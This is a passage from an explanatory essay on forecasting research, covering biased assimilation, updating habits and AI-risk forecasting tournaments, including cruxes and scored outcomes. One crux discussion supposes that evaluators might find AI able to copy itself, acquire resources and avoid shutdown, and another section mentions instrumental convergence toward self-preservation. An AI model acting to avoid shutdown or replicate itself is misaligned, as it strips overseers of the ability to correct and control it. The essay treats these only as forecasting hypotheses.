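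*Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2012), a chapter based on Tetlock's research, reports that overconfidence and clinging to refuted beliefs were common among experts, and more pronounced in those who strongly preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions.

Menand notes in *Everybody's an Expert* that once experts knew the outcome, they also routinely misremembered the probabilities they had given. According to LeCompte, they remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they were and other people's as less accurate. Without a written record, a forecaster may sincerely believe that a wrong forecast was right.

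Open-mindedness also caused errors. Imagining a detailed scenario made experts think it more likely, and the effect was stronger for foxes than for hedgehogs. After working through several scenarios, experts sometimes gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. A fox who reads many vivid stories about AI could make the same mistake.

### Biased assimilation

The experts also accepted new evidence that fitted their views and looked for faults in evidence that didn't, a habit psychologists call biased assimilation. Its best-known demonstration is the death penalty experiment that Jern and colleagues later modelled.

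Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed capital punishment. Each student read about two purported studies, one indicating that the death penalty deters crime and one indicating that it doesn't. Both sides rated the study that supported their view as more convincing. The students also reported that their beliefs had moved further toward their original positions, so the same mixed evidence appeared to push the two sides apart.

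Later researchers found the biased ratings easier to reproduce than the polarization. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation. They also found polarization on capital punishment when participants reported how their own attitudes had changed. But people may misjudge how much their attitudes have changed, so it is safer to ask for their opinion before and after. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* concludes that shifts from a moderate to a more extreme position are real but infrequent. It distinguishes these from cases where a person with no opinion forms a moderate one, which earlier work had also counted as polarization.

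Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested the stronger claim that unwelcome evidence makes people surer of their original view. In one of their three experiments, participants read two reports on the death penalty, with the mix of findings chosen at random, and rated their belief that it deters crime on a seven-point scale before and after. Each report against deterrence lowered that belief by about 0.50 points among conservatives, who tended to favour the death penalty. Each report for deterrence raised it by about 0.30 points among liberals, who tended to oppose it. Both groups moved towards the evidence they presumably liked less.

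Each report against deterrence also lowered belief in deterrence among people with extreme attitudes, by 0.31 points compared with 0.24 for moderates. Reports for deterrence had a positive estimated effect on the extreme group, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Guess and Coppock found no evidence of backlash in any of the three experiments, and a later *Errata* lists eight corrections that leave this conclusion unchanged.

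Distrusting surprising evidence can also be rational. Suppose half of all studies are sound and always find the truth, while the other half are flawed and equally likely to come out either way. If someone who is 90% sure that the death penalty deters crime reads a study that finds it does, they should think there is a 64% chance that the study is sound. If the study finds the opposite, they should give it only a 17% chance. A Bayesian with a strong prior would therefore rate two such studies very differently.

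In this example, though, the two studies should cancel out. The first takes the person from 90% to 96%, and the second brings them back to 90%. An opponent who starts at 10% should likewise end at 10%. If each side instead makes the mistake of treating the unwelcome study as worthless, rather than as probably flawed, they end at 96% and 4%.

Researchers can detect this error by varying the quality of the evidence. A rational sceptic should revise their beliefs more after a strong contrary study than after a weak one. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs openly defended their double standards, arguing that challenges to established knowledge deserve extra scrutiny. But they also responded less than foxes to the quality of the evidence against them, which their argument can't justify.

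### Wishful thinking

People often want their beliefs to be true, which makes it hard to tell whether hope or expectation distorts a forecast. To separate the two, researchers need to study people who expect one thing and want another, such as an AI researcher who fears AGI but expects it soon. If such people overestimate the chance that AGI arrives soon, their beliefs are a more likely cause than their hopes.

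Tetlock's extreme pessimists overestimated the chance of change for the worse, which most of them presumably didn't want. Wishful thinking could explain the extreme optimists' errors, but excessive faith in a theory could explain the errors of both groups. This is indirect evidence for the second explanation, because people can also hope for bad news that would embarrass a government they oppose.

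Guess and Coppock measured support for the death penalty separately from belief that it deters crime. Among moderates, each report for deterrence raised belief in deterrence by 0.25 points but support for the death penalty by only 0.06. Reports against deterrence lowered belief by 0.24 and support by 0.13. People's beliefs about a fact can evidently change much more than their policy preferences do.

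Forecasters may also want to protect their self-image. *When Beliefs Yield* reports results suggesting that this motive partly explains both biased assimilation and resistance to persuasion. It could affect even people who dread the outcome they forecast. Someone known for warning about AI might find it hard to abandon a short timeline, and someone known for debunking hype might find it equally hard to adopt one.

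None of these findings shows how much desire alone shifts a probability. Prediction markets are another possible source of evidence, since partisan traders bet money on the side they favour.

### Small, frequent updates

Tetlock's hedgehogs changed their minds too little, but good forecasters don't necessarily make big changes. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The tournament had 481 geopolitical questions, which stayed open for a median of 81 days. Participants could revise their forecasts whenever they liked.

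The researchers measured how often people updated their forecasts, how far they moved each time, and how often they re-entered the same number. They measured these habits on a random half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on particular questions would not create a false link between habits and accuracy. They repeated this with 50 random splits.

The average participant made two forecasts per question and changed their forecast by 20 percentage points per update. People who made smaller updates tended to be more accurate, as did people who updated more often. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time. Atanasov and colleagues split participants at the median on both habits, with the results shown below. They report Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, twice the range of the scale defined earlier.

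| Typical updates | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Large, frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Small, frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

Forecasters who made small, frequent updates were almost perfectly calibrated. But calibration accounts for only about 15% of the accuracy gap between them and forecasters who made large, infrequent updates. The other 85% comes from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

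People who made small updates tended to start with better forecasts, so they had less to correct. Those who updated frequently started no better than others but became more accurate over time. Re-entering an old forecast was associated with slightly lower accuracy, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for intelligence and other personal measures.

Telling people to make smaller updates would probably make their forecasts less accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues shrank everyone's updates in a simulation, the final forecasts got worse by up to 4%. Making updates 20–30% larger improved them by about 0.3%. So participants underreacted slightly overall, yet their forecasts moved too much on Augenblick and Rabin's test. Both can be true if forecasts swing back and forth too widely but still stop short of the right final probability.

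A person with an unshakeable prior would make small updates, as good forecasters do. Update frequency helps to tell the two apart, since forecasters who made small, infrequent updates did much worse than those who made small, frequent ones. An hour of training made updates smaller and more frequent.

### How far this applies to AI

Most of these questions had a base rate and an answer within months or years, and AGI questions lack both. Hedgehogs resisted correction even with these advantages, so forecasters who must wait decades for an answer will probably resist it at least as much.

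The defence that a forecast was "just off on timing" is especially hard to challenge for AGI. Suppose someone is 75% confident in a theory that implied a 60% chance of AGI by now, while the rival theory implied a 5% chance. If AGI hasn't arrived, they can fairly say that their theory has survived, but their confidence in it should fall to 56%.

The direction of the hedgehogs' errors may not carry over to AI. Political experts predicted too much change, but in the 18 months that Todd examined, forecasters expected too little AI progress. The political results may therefore not support scepticism about AI. Tetlock's simple extrapolation rule, "more of the same", is also ambiguous when applied to AI. It could mean that models stay about as capable as they are, or that they keep improving at the recent rate.

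Small, frequent updates may also be a poorer sign of skill in AI forecasting. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results might not apply to fields such as clinical trials, where evidence arrives in a few highly informative steps. A major model release can be similarly informative, and a good forecaster might change a probability by 20 percentage points in a day because of one.

Their participants had little personal stake in the answers, since most lived in the United States and the questions concerned other countries. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, cites research by Tetlock and others showing that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Many AI forecasters have built careers, reputations or investments around a view of how the technology will develop, so they have more to lose by changing their minds.

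## Tournaments in which opposed forecasters argue

Tetlock later helped run two projects in which people with opposite views about AI risk argued for weeks or months. If argument can shift strong priors about AI, it had a better chance of doing so in these projects than in almost any survey or public debate.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Ezra Karger, an economist who organised it with Tetlock and others, described its four stages in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published as *#200* (2024):

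1. Each participant gave forecasts in private, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise one last time.

Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage and produced more than five million words. They all forecast the main risks to humanity, and each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), counts 59 questions and reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The expert teams mixed specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and climate, so many of the people debating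 AI extinction were experts in other fields.

The organisers set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a proper scoring rule. They couldn't pay anyone in 2100, so on the long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting what other superforecasters and experts would say. To encourage persuasion, they had teammates vote on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and gave the winners cash prizes. But for 2100 the organisers mainly report participants' own beliefs, which earned participants nothing, so the prizes gave them much more reason to argue well than to change their minds.

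### What the two groups forecast

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. These are the median final forecasts that Hadshar reports:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
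| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' medians come from only about 30 people. The superforecasters' medians come from 88, more than the 80 superforecasters Hadshar counts in the whole tournament, so Hadshar's totals for the two groups are probably swapped.

The experts and superforecasters both gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids, for which base rates exist, so the experts weren't simply more worried about everything. The two groups disagreed only moderately about AI's abilities. The experts' median forecast for when an AI system would have written three New York Times bestsellers was 2038, and the superforecasters' was 2050.

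The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed much more about what those abilities would do to the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the global economy would grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, this raised the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been nine times the superforecasters' and was now six times as high. When participants instead supposed a year of 15% growth by 2070, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about whether AI will transform the economy that fast, though only 23 experts answered.

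### How far they moved

Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters' median moved away from the experts' view, falling from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but on the log-odds scale it shrank by less than a fifth.

Even this may overstate the effect of argument. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that news about AI safety during the tournament might explain the fall in the experts' median. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the first and last medians describe different sets of people. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median would have fallen even if nobody changed their mind. Karger thinks the people who left wouldn't have changed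 their forecasts much, but agrees that dropout is a big problem for measuring changes in belief.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither superforecasters nor specialists materially changed the other group's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if participants were Bayesians carefully weighing clues about the distant future. When specialists put a risk at 3% and superforecasters, who have excellent track records, put it at 0.4%, each group's estimate usually gives the other some evidence about the risk.

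Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where no answer would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

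### Looking for cruxes in 2023

The organisers then tried a smaller, more intensive format called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common.

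Participants read background material, wrote forecasts, debated online and joined video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
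|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, so news influenced them as much as the sceptics' arguments did. Rosenberg and colleagues later published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

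A reader of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covers forecasting, objected that the result mostly reflects selection, because people chosen as the most sceptical superforecasters and the most worried experts will still be the most sceptical and most worried at the end. This is a fair objection to any claim about forecasters in general, since the study included few people with moderate views, who might have moved much further. Selection can also make views appear to shift. People chosen for an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one the next time because part of the first answer was noise, which could account for some of the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20%. The study is better evidence about whether long discussion moves people who already hold strong priors, but 22 people is a small sample.

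Adversarial collaborations on other subjects also often end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participating scholars reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Some of them credited joint studies with showing when each side's theory held. Forecasters of AI risk cannot run a joint experiment on human extinction, so they have fewer ways to resolve their disagreements.

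Participants spent much of the 2023 project looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change their forecasts of catastrophe. They considered about 40 candidates, most of which would resolve by 2030. For each one, they estimated how likely the event in question was and how their forecast would change if it did or didn't happen.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but it would have raised their median forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If evaluators found no such abilities by 2030, the concerned group would be somewhat reassured. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

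That sounds like stubbornness, but perfectly rational people would often produce similar results, because Bayesians never expect their own forecasts to shift on average. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 25% and a sceptic at 1% both give an invented crux a 50% chance:

| | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
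| Gap in percentage points | 38.1 | 9.9 | 24 |

The answer to the crux would move the concerned forecaster by 15 points either way and greatly change the sceptic's odds, but the expected gap between them would stay at exactly 24 points. The gap can shrink on average only if the two give the crux different probabilities, or if one forecast might overtake the other. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the related point that two sides with a large disagreement would already disagree less if a single question could be expected to remove much of it.

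A better measure of open-mindedness is how far each person expects evidence to move their forecast. At least half the participants in each group had a crux that was at least 5–10% as informative to them as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. For a concerned participant whose forecast is 25%, Rosenberg and colleagues compare this to a question with a 20% chance of a yes, where a yes would lower the forecast to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%.

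The two groups wanted different evidence, however. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to involve AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' tended to involve lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities weren't strong cruxes for either group, so the benchmark results that dominate public debate may do little to settle this dispute.

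Karger mentions two limits to the exercise. Participants considered one crux at a time, so several surprises in the same direction might change their forecasts much more than any single answer would. They might also be wrong about how they would react, and Karger knows of no good data on whether people can predict their own updates.

### Speed or outcome

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years. The concerned group's median forecast was a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics' was 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance, and the concerned group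 gave it 88%.

The groups may disagree only about speed, and their answers about who will be in control fit that reading. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Most sceptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work this century, but expected people to stay in charge for centuries afterwards. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a "long tail" of tasks would still need humans.

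But speed can't be the whole explanation, because the thousand-year question also covered more kinds of harm. If the sceptics thought the risk was the same every year, a 30% chance over a thousand years would imply about 2.7% by 2100. That is more than 20 times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe. Either they expect the risk to grow after 2100, or much of their 30% comes from less severe outcomes, or both.

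The groups also disagreed about how society would respond to powerful AI. According to Karger, the sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop it by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of coordinated decisions or high costs, while the concerned group gave a 4% chance. If powerful AI came into wide use and humanity survived, the concerned group were more confident than the sceptics that people would be well off.

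The thousand-year medians deserve less weight than the forecasts for 2100. They come from 22 people with no incentive for accuracy and no comparable track record, and many participants in both groups said they had no confidence about distant events. Two groups that know very little could both answer "about a third" without agreeing on much. Still, these sceptics don't think AI is harmless, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

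### Was the debate too shallow?

Some participants in the 2022 tournament thought few minds changed because the debate was poor. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he noticed that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had disappointed people before. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

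McCluskey's main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how AI could understand causality. He pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of causes, and they came to think the problem might be solvable. But they probably had other objections that they never described. McCluskey blamed this on the number of questions, because the organisers asked participants to work on at least 15 each. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability.

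Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described similar frustrations. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Most of their dozen or so teammates used anonymous usernames. Another participant wanted to set up calls because they doubted that comment threads were adequate for such complex subjects.

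The organisers accept part of this. Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent and others like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates, a superforecaster would dismiss them as one philosopher's opinion, and neither would make progress. Karger would now ask fewer questions and structure the debate more.

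Even so, shallow debate probably isn't the main reason the disagreement persisted. The institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The 2023 project dealt with a single subject, included video calls and had each person spend far more time on AI, but the two sides still ended far apart. Karger sees no evidence that spending a thousand hours instead of 50 to 100 would have resolved the disagreement.

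The organisers also say that both groups in 2023 could summarise each other's arguments well, but the evidence for this is mixed. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group began the description of its own position with the argument that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this argument out.

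Unfamiliarity with the subject is a related explanation. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many tournament participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and doubted that they could absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that even among 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field's respondents weren't the tournament's, but the finding makes Alexander's suspicion more plausible for 2022. Unfamiliarity can't explain the 2023 result, because the sceptics that year spent a median of 80 hours almost entirely on this subject.

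### Were the incentives too weak?

Participants had little to gain or lose from their forecasts for 2100, so they may simply have kept whatever view they arrived with.

The incentives for forecasting asteroid risk in 2100 were just as weak as those for forecasting AI risk, yet the two groups gave almost identical answers about asteroids. Weak incentives alone therefore don't make forecasters disagree. They could still matter on questions without a base rate, where forecasters have more freedom to believe what suits them, as Karger and colleagues propose. Testing this would require stronger incentives on the same question, and no one has found a way to provide them for 2100 without relying on other people's opinions.

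### Stubbornness or different priors

It is hard to tell whether participants held on to their views more firmly than the evidence justified or reasoned coherently from very different priors.

The extreme long-range forecasts, one of Karger and colleagues' two findings, are weak evidence of stubbornness. Karger points out that a flat line and an exponential curve look much alike near the start, so someone who expects an exponential and someone who doesn't could agree about 2024 and disagree enormously about 2100 without any bias. The other finding, that people overestimated how worried others were, is stronger evidence. A person who expects others to share their alarm, and then finds that most don't, should usually become less alarmed. The experts' median did halve, so some of them may have done so.

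One reader of the institute's summary suspected that the concerned side had a motive for its views. The reader argued that AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. The reader conceded that superforecasters might have biases too. Such motives are plausible, but neither study measured them.

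Other evidence better fits the explanation that the two groups have different priors. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly concludes that the two sides differ mainly in their causal models and forecasts, and less in their moral values. The sceptics' response to the METR crux also looks like that of people who hold a strong prior but still update on evidence, since going from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about ten.

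The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Another reader pointed out that this is a difference in worldview only if the group trusts such arguments on other subjects too. If the group trusts these arguments only when the conclusion is that AI is dangerous, it is special pleading. The same check applies to sceptics who demand real-world demonstrations of AI risk but not of other risks they accept.

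The best cruxes were about whether particular people would change their minds. The concerned group expected to update most if alignment researchers did so by 2030, and the sceptics if superforecasters did. Neither of these was a top crux for the other side. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason these cruxes ranked so high is that when people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something. But the difference between the two groups' cruxes also means that each side gave the other's judgement little weight, and in that case months of contact will achieve little even if everyone updates correctly on what they hear.

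Alexander's reaction to the tournament shows how this happens. He had put the chance of AI extinction at 33% and lowered it to 20–25% after reading the results. He didn't lower it further, mainly because McCluskey's account had convinced him that the other side's arguments were bad. A superforecaster who had watched an expert defer to Toby Ord could have drawn the same conclusion about the experts. Track records could give one side a reason to defer to the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's short-range questions now have known outcomes, so the groups' accuracy on those can be compared.

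The medians of 0.12% and 20% can't both be good estimates of the same risk, so at least one group in the 2023 project was far off, however coherently it reasoned. The project's records can be used to test for stubbornness, because participants wrote down how the answer to each crux would change their forecasts, and most of those questions resolve by 2030. If the answers contradict a participant's expectations and their forecast moves much less than they said it would, a coherent prior won't explain the shortfall.

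## Scored forecasts compared by what the forecasters believed

By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions, a total that probably counts each deadline separately. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in September 2025. The superforecasters had been much less worried about AI than the AI experts, so comparing the two groups' scores is a direct but rough test of whether either set of beliefs goes with better forecasts.

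### Where the experts did better

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to this result and to the scores language models reached on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (the knowledge test described earlier) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages).

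| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. Their log scores are −3.8 and −2.5. Both groups did badly, but the log score separates them more clearly because the difference between their log scores depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which was nearly four.

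An average of 9.7% doesn't by itself show poor calibration, because someone who divides the possible benchmark scores into ten equally likely bands will give 10% to whichever one occurs. The errors are better evidence of bias because they were all in the same direction. Models did better on the benchmarks than either group expected, and the Olympiad result came early. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt in which superforecasters and AI experts also underestimated progress on MATH.

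If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same improvement in language models probably caused all four. If they count as one result, the ratio is only between two and four, which is weak evidence that the experts understood AI better.

The number of AI experts was also small. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that only five experts forecast whether AGI would exist by 2030, and nine forecast the date of a less demanding milestone. About 30 superforecasters answered each of these questions. If similar numbers answered the scored questions, one or two unusual forecasts could have shifted the expert figures considerably.

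Todd found the same order in a more recent comparison of forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd's own forecasts underestimated progress, although Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

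People who expected more from AI tended to make better AI forecasts in this period. However, progress was fast, which favours anyone inclined to predict fast progress, whether from good judgement or from enthusiasm. Distinguishing good judgement from enthusiasm would require forecasts scored over a year of slow progress.

### Where the experts did worse

Climate technology provides something close to that slow year. Both groups expected faster progress than occurred, and this time the experts were further off.

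| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people, but both groups may have tended to expect fast progress in their own field. That tendency would have made forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Six questions are too few to establish this, but they are a reason not to attribute the AI experts' lead entirely to insight.

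Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, not a statistically significant difference. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The groups' similar overall scores don't rule out a real difference on AI, because most of the questions were about other subjects. If we treat the four AI outcomes as yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier scores on them were better by about 0.23 on average. Scoring only 0.03 worse on each of the other 34 questions would cancel that lead. Which group appears better therefore depends largely on the choice of questions.

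Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A prior that little will change does well on such questions, but it did badly on AI benchmarks, where the trend was steep. Participants' median forecasts were much more accurate than typical individual ones, but they didn't outperform trend extrapolation either.

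### Short-range accuracy and long-range fears

The institute also compared individual participants' short-range accuracy with their various forecasts of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so they gave no reason to lean towards the views of participants who were more worried about the year 2100 or those who were less worried.

This result counts against the popular claims that people who fear AI are bad forecasters and that anyone who forecasts well comes to fear it. It is weaker evidence that accuracy and beliefs are unrelated, because a few dozen questions measure skill poorly. If the true correlation between skill and worry about AI is 0.3, and skill explains 30% of the variation in people's scores while luck explains the rest, the expected correlation between scores and worry is 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. With 110 people, roughly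 the number who stayed to the end of the tournament, a correlation must be about 0.19 to reach the usual threshold for significance, so one of 0.16 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Beliefs are also hard to measure. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. The two extra years can hardly explain the difference, so some people would count as sceptics on one question and believers on the other. Such misclassification makes any real link between belief and accuracy look weaker.

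The correlation would also probably be small even with perfect measurement, because most of the scored questions had nothing to do with what the two sides disagree about. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in the 2040s has no particular reason to expect more bioweapons or cheaper hydrogen in 2024.

### Forecasters who expected human-level AI early

A survey on AI progress in 2025 had questions much closer to the dispute. AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through its AI newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that half of them expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Most of the 73% who claimed professional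 or academic experience in AI had five years or less.

If people with such views generally exaggerate AI progress, their forecasts for 2025 should have been too high, but the results were mixed. The last column gives the share of 80% intervals that contained the outcome, among the roughly one third of respondents who gave valid intervals.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
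|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
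| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | 2% | about 0.6% | 73.0% |

Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so the interval figure for that benchmark may be out of date.

On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters overshot because they expected companies to train models specifically for the test, and because benchmark scores often rise quickly once models start doing well. On Cybench, many expected companies to avoid publicising high scores that would suggest dangerous hacking ability. Epoch AI also found that some respondents reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed rather than extrapolating from earlier scores.

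The revenue forecast was the largest underestimate. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion supplied with the question, which was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seemed to expect revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point, but revenue grew almost fivefold. These forecasters underestimated AI revenue over the next 12 months even though they expected AI to outperform every worker within about 15 years.

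The forecasters made a similar mix of errors about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and 65% for the model autonomy rating. Both rose. The median forecast was only 30% for a rise from medium to high in the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but that rating rose too. The average Brier score of these three forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

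Public concern is the one clear case in which the error leaned the way these forecasters' worries would suggest. They predicted that about three times as many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem as actually did. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters just picked a round number. Still, Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated how worried others were. *AI 2027* contained a similar error. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call public salience their scenario's biggest predictive error, though they also question whether they chose a good measure of it. People who are alarmed about AI may therefore forecast the technology better than they forecast how alarmed other people will become.

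### Early timelines against later ones

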